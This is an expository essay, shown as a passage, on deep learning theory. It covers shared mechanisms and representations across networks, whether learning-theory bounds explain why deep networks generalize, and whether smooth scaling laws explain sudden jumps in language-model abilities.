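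This work comes closest to showing that training must produce the waves, but only for two-layer networks with small initial weights. The derivation for the full set of sums is clean, and a further theorem bounds the error from training on a noisy sample of them. Nobody has extended these results to the deeper networks in which the number of frequencies drops from about n/2 to a few.

The symmetry of the data explains why neurons across a whole class of networks learn waves rather than some other pattern, and the random seed hardly matters. Why a particular neuron learned frequency 5 rather than frequency 3 is a separate question. The seed explains most of that, because it determined which frequency had an advantage at the start of training.

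### Do larger models converge?

For photos and ordinary text, researchers have no known algorithm to look for, so they usually compare representations. They show two models the same inputs and measure how similarly the models arrange them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text.

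*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size distorts the evidence. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs give even unrelated models a positive score, which grows with the number of neurons per layer relative to the number of inputs. Other measures count how many of an input's nearest neighbors in one model are also its nearest neighbors in the other. With ten neighbors and 1,000 inputs, unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbors (10/999), whatever the models' width.

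Deeper pairs of models also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling one model's inputs, so that each was paired with the wrong input in the other, and recalculating the scores, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Image and text models still gave inputs similar neighbors, but the distances differed, even between neighbors. For example, two models might both place a terrier closest to a corgi and a cat second closest, while one puts the cat twice as far from the corgi as the terrier and the other puts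 it five times as far.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after calibration, models of images and text also agree about relations across the whole arrangement, and that this agreement generally increases with the models' capacity. The convergence weakens as the measure requires closer agreement about distances. These results fit part of the earlier finding but contradict the claim that only neighborhoods converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the reported link between similarity and performance holds only for the neighbor measure, and that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. For now, the statement that models converge is incomplete unless one also specifies the measure.

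Two networks can have similar representations but use different mechanisms. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms both begin by placing the numbers on the same circles and differ only in the steps that follow.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a method for comparing mechanisms without first describing them. The method makes variants of a model by altering parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. If two models share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first model than to the second. The score is near 1 when the two models can't be told apart this way and near 0 when they easily can.

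They checked the method on transformers built by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. They then tested real language models on sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier researchers, working by hand, had also found one circuit shared across the Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2.

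If this holds up, studying a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could stand in for studying one with 2.8 billion. But the test on language models relied on circuits that others had already found, because it requires knowing which parts are safe to alter. The result also depends on the chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva show that trying to define "same algorithm" without choosing a level leads to absurd definitions, so the question of how coarse a description should be arises here too.

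### What would settle it

For modular addition, researchers could fix the abstract algorithm and a rule for locating it before looking at any new network. The rule might use a Fourier transform to find the frequencies and allow only linear maps, since an unrestricted map could find almost any algorithm. They would then predict the results of interventions. In the clock-face network with frequencies 1 and 5, moving both circles forward by one hour should change the answer to 9 + 5 from 2 to 3. Moving only the frequency-1 circle should leave the answer at 2 but cut its lead over the next-best answer from 1 to 0.5.

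One mechanism would explain the class if such predictions held in networks with new architectures, learning rules and seeds, and failed in networks that had only memorized their training sums. If the map had to be adjusted for each network, the networks would mostly share a description rather than a mechanism.

Other groups would provide a harder test. Clock arithmetic with a prime n has about the least structure a group can have, and permutations have the most. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for all the groups in between, but have not tested any of them. They would also need to define an approximate coset for those groups strictly enough that a network could fail to have one.

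## Do theorems about learning explain why deep networks generalize?

A network that adds on a clock face gets new sums right because its method works for every sum. Nobody has found a comparable method inside the networks that recognize photos, so their success on new photos needs another explanation. Researchers have sought one in statistical learning theory, the main mathematical theory of learning from examples, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Its theorems give conditions under which a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones.

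### A bound for every model at once

A model's training error is the share of training photos that it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that the model mislabels a new photo from the same source. The theorems concern the gap between these two errors.

If someone picks a model before collecting any photos, the gap is easy to bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²) for m independently sampled photos. With 50,000 photos, the chance of a gap of more than 1 percentage point is less than 1 in 10,000.

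A trained network is different because training chose it to fit those same photos. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a good chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, so it would be a mistake to pick out that person afterwards and conclude that the coin is biased. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) presents uniform convergence as the remedy. This method bounds the gap for every model in the class at once, so the bound covers whichever model training selects.

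For a finite class H, the probability that at least one model has a gap larger than ε is at most the number of models times Hoeffding's figure. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model in the class has a gap larger than

√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With 50,000 photos and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Class | Natural log of its size | Bound on the gap |
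|---|---|---|
| One model | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models | 693 | 0.08 |
| Every setting of a million 32-bit weights | 22 million | 15 |

Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 15 rules nothing out. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a sharper bound on the true error of models with no training errors, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m. This bound is 0.014 for the second class and about 440 for the third.

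The theorem does explain why engineers can rely on scores on held-out photos to choose among trained models, as they do every day. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this choice is itself learning from a finite class. If engineers compare 1,000 networks on 10,000 held-out photos, all 1,000 scores are probably within 2.3 percentage points of the networks' true accuracies, so luck probably added little to the winner's score.

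Infinite classes need another measure of size, called capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. For two labels, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight ways but cannot separate four points in all sixteen. A class has uniform convergence exactly when its capacity is finite. A class can have infinite capacity even with a single parameter. For example, the curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on suitably placed points.

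### Networks that memorize noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

| Network | Weights | New photos right after training on true labels | Training photos right, random labels | New photos right, random labels |
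|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With the true labels, all three networks classified every training photo correctly. With random labels, they still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only somewhat longer. They did no better than guessing on new photos, because the random labels contained no pattern to learn. In a similar test on ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels.

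This is a serious problem for any bound that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the number of photos, because all of these were the same in both runs. With random labels the small Inception had a gap of 90 percentage points. A bound that covers both runs must therefore allow a gap of 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels. Limiting the bound to the part of the model class that training can reach does not solve the problem, because training fit the random labels perfectly, so that part must be very flexible too.

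Regularizers, the techniques that engineers use to discourage overfitting, do not explain most of the networks' success. The figures in the table come from networks trained without them. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping and weight decay, the small Inception made a useful improvement, from 85.75% to 89.05%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the same kind of experiment to separate optimization from generalization, since a network can fit its training data perfectly without generalizing at all.

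A network doesn't have to be large to memorize its training labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 photos of 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, that is 103,072 weights.

### A second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model class grows. Textbooks used to describe only the first fall, when the class captures more of the real pattern, and the rise, when it also captures noise. They warned that a model that fits its training data perfectly will usually do badly on new data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that the error rises only until the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point it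 falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent and found it in decision trees and other methods as well as in neural networks.

Their proposed explanation is that a larger class can contain a smoother perfect fit. For the model trained only on 1 + 1 = 2, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights has weights of 1 and 1, which gives a sum of 2. With a single input of 1, the weight would have to be 2, and its square is 4. With four such inputs, weights of 0.5 would fit, and their squares sum to 1. For linear models, gradient descent started from zero finds this smallest perfect fit without an explicit penalty on large weights.

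Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. This early date is evidence against double descent being peculiar to deep learning, though it doesn't explain why double descent happens.

### Simple classes and simple models

Many researchers now explain the success of deep networks by saying that training tends to find simple models among those that fit the data. This resembles Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this preference for simplicity is a different principle from the one learning theory supports.

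In the classical theory, a learner can get a guarantee by using a class of low capacity, or by arranging classes in order of capacity and accepting some training errors in return for a model from a simpler class. Deep networks do neither, since their classes are enormous and they often make no training errors. Their success doesn't refute the theorems, because the theorems' conditions are not met and a learner may succeed without a guarantee.

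Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that noisy labels limit how small the gap can get. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, even the best possible model has a true error of 10%, so a model with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 points however many photos it learns from. Their conclusion that bounds on the gap are vacuous for such models seems too strong, because a bound of 12 points would still be informative. But no bound that shrinks to zero as the data grow can hold for these models.

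The newer explanations have three steps: training favors some of the models that fit the data perfectly over others, the favored models are simple, and simple models generalize well. Researchers have proved versions of the first step, for example for linear models trained by gradient descent. Sterkenburg and colleagues find no proof of the third step. The classical theorems cannot provide one, because they concern the simplicity of a whole class of models rather than of the individual models in it.

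For example, suppose someone fills 1,000 tables with random labels for every possible photo, before seeing any data. Each table is about as complex as a model can be. But because there are only 1,000 of them, the bound above implies that with 50,000 photos, each table's training error is probably within about 1 percentage point of its true error. Both errors will be about 90% for every table, which the theorem allows because it limits only the difference between them.

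The simplicity of a single model also depends on the language used to describe it. If a programming language has a one-word command for a particular set of a million weights, the network with those weights is very simple in that language. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that this makes a general theorem about simple models unlikely, and that people have been appealing to "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem.

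### A guarantee for short descriptions

Wilson replies, in effect, that the theorem has existed for decades. One gives each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights of all the models add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The proof is nearly the same as for a finite class, except that each model gets a share of the permitted failure probability δ in proportion to its weight, rather than an equal share. If a model with a K-bit description has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, then a 1,000-bit model has a gap of at most 0.08, the same bound as in the class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, even though the class now contains every possible program. One description must not be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.

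Wilson calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias. It leaves every model available but favors some. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty that doubles with each power of x. A coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 1,024 if it is on x¹⁰, so the fit uses high powers only when they match the data enough better to outweigh the penalty. This polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly but still gives a reasonable curve for structured data, much as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did with photos. So memorizing noise and generalizing from real data are compatible even in a model as familiar as a polynomial.

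The bound also gives useful numbers for real networks. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who guaranteed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. They got this guarantee by training networks in a form that compresses well. Wilson responds to the complaint that such networks are unrealistic by noting that they often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that later bounds for language models with billions of weights don't use this kind of compression.

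Capacity is the same in both runs of the random-label experiment, but description length can differ. Listing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorized them can almost never have a shorter description, because anyone with the network and the photos could recover the labels. The bound on the gap between its training and test error rates is then at least 1.07, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1. No useful guarantee is possible for this network, since it can only guess the labels of new photos. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, which could make the bound small enough to be useful.

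### Does this close the gap?

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions. Whether they do depends on the learning problem, so the theorem alone does not explain deep networks' success.

The theorem holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that don't favor short descriptions. If we gave each of 1,000 random tables a weight of 1/1,000, those tables would get a better guarantee than any short program. Short descriptions are a good choice because short programs can fit real photos and random tables cannot.

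But the classical theorem doesn't explain why any of its models should fit the data either. Its finite class is the special case in which all the models have equal weight. Both theorems guarantee low error only if some favored model fits the data, and whether one does depends on the problem. The claim that no theorem connects the simplicity of individual models with generalization therefore seems too strong for description length, though it is more convincing for smoothness and small network weights. Most bounds based on the size of the network weights use that size to define a class of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that these bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly.

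However, the classical bound for a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models is known before training and applies whatever the data turn out to be. Wilson's bound becomes informative only after training has produced a model that someone can compress. It can explain why that model generalizes, but not why training on photos leads to compressible models.

On this second question, Wilson notes that larger networks often end up easier to compress than smaller ones, perhaps because settings that tolerate small changes to the weights take up a growing share of the possible settings as networks get larger. In one experiment, researchers drew weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way. This suggests that most settings that fit the data perfectly also generalize well, so training doesn't need a clever way to find them. Wilson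 still calls it an open question why the preference is stronger in larger networks.

Wilson answers the problem of language with the invariance theorem. Adding a compiler lets a program written in one language run in another, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the shortest compiler. Wilson estimates this at no more than kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But the bound depends on the number of examples, not on how much disk space they occupy, so the choice of language matters a good deal for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos, and hardly at all for a very large dataset. For a model with a 4,000-bit description trained on 50,000 photos, the bound is 0.17, and one extra kilobyte raises it to 0.29. With 50 million photos, the same kilobyte raises it only from 0.005 to 0.009.

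### Learning without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems show that any explanation of this kind must rely partly on what the world is like. Suppose each photo is labeled dog or cat, a learner has seen the labels of all photos but one, and all possible labelings are equally likely. For every labeling in which the last photo is a dog, there is an otherwise identical one in which it is a cat, so any prediction the learner makes is right in exactly half of the cases. The same reasoning applies to any number of unseen photos, so no learner beats guessing on them when averaged over all possible labelings.

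A related theorem states that for every learning method there is some source of data on which it probably does badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that neither result makes general theorems about learning impossible. Uniform convergence holds for every source of data, provided that the training and test examples are independent samples from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee a low error. If the labels are random, a learner with a simple class will have a high training error, while a network will memorize the labels and do badly only on the test examples. Uniform convergence can explain why the first learner's training error is a reliable guide to its test error, but it can't explain why any learner's training error is low.

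*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), which Wilson co-wrote, argues that the average over all labelings has little to do with practice because almost all labelings are patternless. Of all the ways to label a set of photos "dog" or "cat", fewer than one in 500 have a description even ten bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. Real problems have far more structure, and neural networks favor the same kind of structure. This is why even networks designed for photos can have guarantees of generalization on tables of data.

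This is a plausible assumption about the world, but Sterkenburg and colleagues warn against supporting it with the success of machine learning, because it is supposed to explain that success. They discuss two alternatives to the claim that the world is simple. One is that the way people classify things and collect data produces simple patterns, although this is less plausible for text that companies gather from the internet. The other is to look for the structure that matters in each domain instead of a general principle.

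### What photos have in common

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that classical theory cannot explain generalization because it allows the data to have any distribution, including ones that make learning very hard, while real photos have very particular statistics.

In the 1990s, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The photos had the same statistics at different magnifications. The strength of the variation in brightness fell with spatial frequency k in proportion to 1/k^1.81, so doubling the frequency divided it by about 3.5. Turning every pixel black or white changed the exponent only to 1.80. Ruderman reproduced such a law by modeling an image as overlapping cardboard shapes of many apparent sizes, each a single shade of gray. At every scale, brightness changes little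 within an object and jumps at its edge.

Other researchers have found similar power laws in images of handwritten digits, clothing and ordinary scenes, but not in random noise. The weights of trained networks also develop statistics unlike those of the random matrices they started as. Batterman and Woodward take these findings as evidence that networks learn the correlations in their data. The evidence is suggestive, but a resemblance between the two sets of statistics doesn't show that a network's answers depend on that resemblance.

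These power laws concern pairs of pixels. Batterman and Woodward think that pairs can help show where one object ends and another begins, but that telling dogs from cats requires correlations among three or more pixels. A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose each image has three pixels, white (1) or black (0), and each class contains four equally common images:

| | Class A | Class B |
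|---|---|---|
| Images | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 111, 100, 010, 001 |
| Chance that a given pixel is white | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a given pair is white | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that all three are white | 0 | 1/4 |

No statistic of single pixels or pairs separates the classes, but the triples do.

For real images, they used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and made every pixel black or white. For each digit, they calculated how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white, averaged over all positions and all images of that digit. They then added a third pixel at a fixed offset of 4 and 8 pixels from the first. Digits such as fours and sevens are easier to tell apart in the three-pixel plots than in the two-pixel plots.

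This is modest evidence. The plots show averages for whole classes, and Batterman and Woodward do not report how accurately anyone could classify a single digit from them. The plots also show only that the information is in the data. For evidence that networks use it, Batterman and Woodward cite Refinetti and colleagues, who trained networks on imitations of CIFAR-10 that matched the real photos in progressively more of their statistics. The networks seemed to learn from means and pairwise correlations first and from more complicated correlations later. Batterman and Woodward describe these results as somewhat preliminary.

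They also separate two tasks that people often confuse, explaining why networks generalize and explaining why a particular network made certain decisions. The second is the usual aim of explainable AI. The correlations behind good generalization might be too complicated to translate into ears, snouts or anything else that people recognize, in which case a successful theory of generalization might not help anyone understand a particular label. People might also learn to interpret individual decisions without learning why networks in general do so well. This fits Woodward's account of conditional irrelevance, in which the details that matter depend on the effect to be explained.

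### Is it the data or the network?

A referee objected that any helpful fact about the data can be restated as a limit on the model class. For example, if smooth functions work well on photos and training tends to produce smooth functions, we can define the network's effective class as the smooth functions, and the explanation is again about capacity.

Batterman and Woodward accept that such a restatement is sometimes possible but deny that it makes the data irrelevant. Their best argument is the random-label experiment. The network and its inductive biases are the same whether the labels are real or random, so they cannot explain why it generalizes only with real labels. They add that some helpful facts are hard to restate as limits on the class. For instance, few photos are borderline between a dog and a cat, and this could change without changing the functions a network can compute.

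The argument is sound for that contrast, but it also counts against part of their evidence. Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels, so the power laws were the same in both runs, and only the relation between photos and labels differed. The correlations for each digit are the right kind of evidence, because shuffling the labels would make them nearly the same for every class.

Other contrasts have to be explained by the network. The small Inception and the three-layer perceptron had about the same number of weights, trained on the same photos and made no training errors, but the Inception got 86% of new photos right and the perceptron 52%. The difference must therefore come from the architecture or the way it was trained. Batterman and Woodward can accept this, since they hold that success depends on the fit between the network's inductive biases and the data. The kernel theory of infinitely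 wide networks already explains generalization this way, because the kernel's eigenvalues depend on both the network and the data.

If networks generalize well on photos because photos are smooth and locally correlated, they should do worse on tables of data, such as loan records, which lack those properties. In support, Batterman and Woodward cite research in which methods based on decision trees outperform networks on tables. This is consistent with the guarantees that Wilson and coauthors found for networks on tables, since a network can do better than chance and still lose to a decision tree. But it counts somewhat against the idea that a single preference for simplicity explains success everywhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues see the focus on photos as something of a retreat from the generality of the classical theory, though the results on tables suggest that the narrower focus may be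 justified.

### Good scores for bad reasons

Räz expects a theory of generalization to do more than explain high test scores. It might also show where networks rely on spurious features, and so are accurate for the wrong reasons. Räz argues that we should take what a network finds in its data as an explanation of something in the world only where the network doesn't rely on such features. Besides asking why networks do well rather than overfit, researchers could ask why they do well on some data and badly on other data.

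The bounds cannot do this, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. In the bird photos, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. Suppose that 95% of land birds appear in front of land. A model that uses only the background is wrong 5% of the time. If a model that uses the bird is wrong 6% of the time, the background model is better by the standards of the theory, and it probably has the shorter description too. But on new photos that show each kind of bird equally often in front of land and water, the background model is right only half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the new photos come from a different source.

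A theory based on the structure of data has a better chance. If it identified the correlations that a kind of network picks up, researchers could check which of them depend on where the photos came from. But if Batterman and Woodward are right that these correlations may not match any human category, researchers might learn that a network depends on something unreliable without learning that it is the water.

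### Experiments that could decide

To help settle the dispute over simplicity, researchers could fix a description language and a compression method, then apply them to ordinary trained networks. Since the perceptron fitted its training photos perfectly but got about 48% of new ones wrong, Wilson's bound already implies that it almost certainly has no description shorter than about 33,000 bits in any language chosen in advance. The bound doesn't imply that the small Inception has a much shorter one. If the small Inception did have one, and if description length also predicted which of many new networks generalize best on many new datasets, simplicity would explain a good deal. If reasonable languages ranked the networks differently, Sterkenburg and colleagues would be right that the choice of language is a substantial assumption.

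One could test how much local structure in photos matters by applying the same random shuffle to the pixels of every training and test photo. Specifying a shuffle of 1,024 positions takes fewer than 9,000 bits, so the correct labeling would remain nearly as simple as before. A perceptron should do as well as before, because it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. Inception should do worse, because it applies its filters to neighboring pixels. If it fell to the perceptron's 52%, local structure would account for Inception's original 33-point lead, but something else would have to explain why both still beat the 10% expected from guessing.

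The hardest test of Batterman and Woodward's view would be to predict success on unfamiliar kinds of data. Simon and colleagues also favor accurate predictions of typical behavior over worst-case guarantees, but they concede that nobody has yet found a simple description of real data distributions. Researchers would have to measure the correlations in, say, medical scans, sound recordings and loan records, and predict before training which of these a given network will learn well. They could then photograph the same objects in new surroundings and predict which networks will fail.

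## Do smooth scaling laws explain sudden changes in ability?

Engineers can often forecast how well a language model will predict text on average, although nobody can yet say in advance which photos a new network will label correctly. Average text prediction improves so smoothly as models grow that researchers call the pattern a scaling law. Yet particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, have sometimes appeared abruptly in the same models.

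### Loss as a power of scale

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The measure starts with the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.8 gives 0.22. The average of these values over many tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity.

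As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes, loss falls predictably with the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation, along a power law that looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Doubling the weights would multiply the middle term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and so lower the loss by less than 0.02.

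Nothing in this curve suggests a jump. But the same year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models, another family, did so until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

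### Equal steps and unequal scores

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring rule often produces the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with the same probability, independently of the others, equal improvements per token have very unequal effects:

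| Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The middle column falls in a straight line, while the last column rises sharply. A model in the first row would probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it would score the same as a model with no ability.

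Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became gradual improvement, and when they used larger test sets, the small models' accuracy was low rather than zero. In a collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the right option is the model's first choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

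If the loss on the answer's tokens follows Hoffmann's size term with no floor, raising the probability of each correct token from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers that loss from 0.223 to 0.051 and takes about 75 times as many weights. Such a jump looks sudden only on a chart that covers many factors of ten in model size and includes few models.

Here the scoring rule serves as one of Nagel's bridge principles. Together with a law for token loss, it implies the steep rise. The rise is still real for anyone who needs the right sum, since a ten-digit answer with one wrong digit is no use. But because the rise can be derived this way, it is no longer a reason to think that something changed suddenly inside the model.

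This explanation assumes that loss on the arithmetic answers falls smoothly, but the scaling law does not establish that. The law describes average loss over all kinds of text, and the tokens that answer arithmetic problems are a tiny part of that text. Their loss could stay flat for a long time and then drop, and the average would hardly move. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found something like this in 2024. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their overall loss fell below a threshold, and then they improved. This happened even on scores that gave credit for small gains, so the scoring rule does not explain every case.

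### A smooth curve made of jumps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues instead suppose that a network learns discrete skills, each of which it either has or lacks. On this view, the jumps are real, and the smoothness of the average needs explaining.

Number the skills from the most to the least often needed, and let the share of tokens that require skill k be

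p_k = c · k^−(α+1)

Suppose each token requires one skill, a missing skill adds a fixed amount b to the loss on its tokens, and the network learns the most useful skills first. After n skills, the loss left to remove is b times the total share of the missing ones:

b · Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ bc ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = (bc/α) · n^−α

This is a power law. With α = 1 and bc = 1, each skill's contribution is 1/k², and the remainder should be about 1/n:

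| Skills learned (n) | Loss left, added up exactly | 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009995 | 0.001 |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the remaining loss from 0.01005 to 0.00995, or by 1%. The model goes from failing to succeeding on text that requires that skill, but the change is barely visible in the average loss.

Michaud and colleagues built a set of small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly while the total loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a certain model size, but on many others it declined gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the gradual tokens draw on several skills at once. That may be true, but it makes their account harder to refute, because any gradual curve can be described as the sum of many small steps.

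The model also relates two exponents, which makes it easier to falsify. If a network has to see a skill τ times to learn it, then D tokens are enough to learn the skills with D · p_k ≥ τ. The number of skills learned therefore grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If the number of skills a network can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, the loss should fall with an exponent of α in network size and α/(α+1) in data.

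For Hoffmann's size exponent of 0.34, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. But Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalyzed Hoffmann's data in 2024 and found a mistake in the fit. Their corrected exponents are 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. From 0.35 the model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, well below the corrected 0.37. The mismatch could be due to the model's crude assumption that every skill takes the same number of examples.

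### Rival derivations

*Emergence and Scaling Laws in SGD Learning of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) supports the discrete account. Yunwei Ren and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network whose neurons differ in strength according to a power law. They proved that the learner picks up each neuron abruptly, at its own time, and that the many abrupt learning curves add up to a smooth power law. They derived the jumps from gradient descent, whereas Michaud and colleagues assumed them. However, the inputs were idealized random numbers, and language may be nothing like them.

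The same curve can also arise without any jumps, if a network gets slightly better at everything as it grows. Yizhou Liu and colleagues, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), start from the fact that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions representing different features have to overlap. For two random directions in a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore halves this interference for all features at once, and the loss it causes falls as 1/m, largely regardless of how often each feature occurs. If engineers deepen a network in proportion to its width, the number of weights grows as m³, which gives a size exponent of about 1/3, very close to both fits of Hoffmann's data.

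Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponent for data in a third way in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026). They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. A model trained on more data can use longer contexts. These two measurements were enough to predict the data exponents of small language models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

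Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no framework yet predicts scaling-law exponents robustly in realistic settings. Cagnetta's result is perhaps the closest to an exception, but it covers only one of the exponents, for small models and two collections of text. Even a theory that predicted every exponent correctly would not settle whether abilities appear suddenly, because average loss can follow a power law whether models learn individual skills abruptly, gradually, or in any mixture of the two.

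Neither side of the original dispute considered that chance might help explain sudden jumps in ability. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same network with different random seeds on tasks that require handling longer inputs than those seen in training. The copies tended either to succeed or to fail, with few in between, and larger networks succeeded more often. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of seeds succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after. Someone who trains one network per size, as companies do with their largest models, might see two failures followed by a success and conclude that the ability appears at a threshold size. The jump from failure to success is real for a single network, but the size at which it appears depends partly on the random seed.

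### When the line bends

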